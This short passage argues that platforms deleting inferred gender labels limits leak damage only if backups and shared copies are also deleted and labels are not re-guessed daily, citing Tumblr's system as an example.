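Deleting gender labels limits the damage from a leak and prevents a platform from building up a record of someone's label changing from "male" to "female". The platform would also have to delete backups and any copies it had shared. It also could not make a new guess every day, as Tumblr's system did, because deleting a label each night and recreating it each morning would expose the user almost as much as keeping it.
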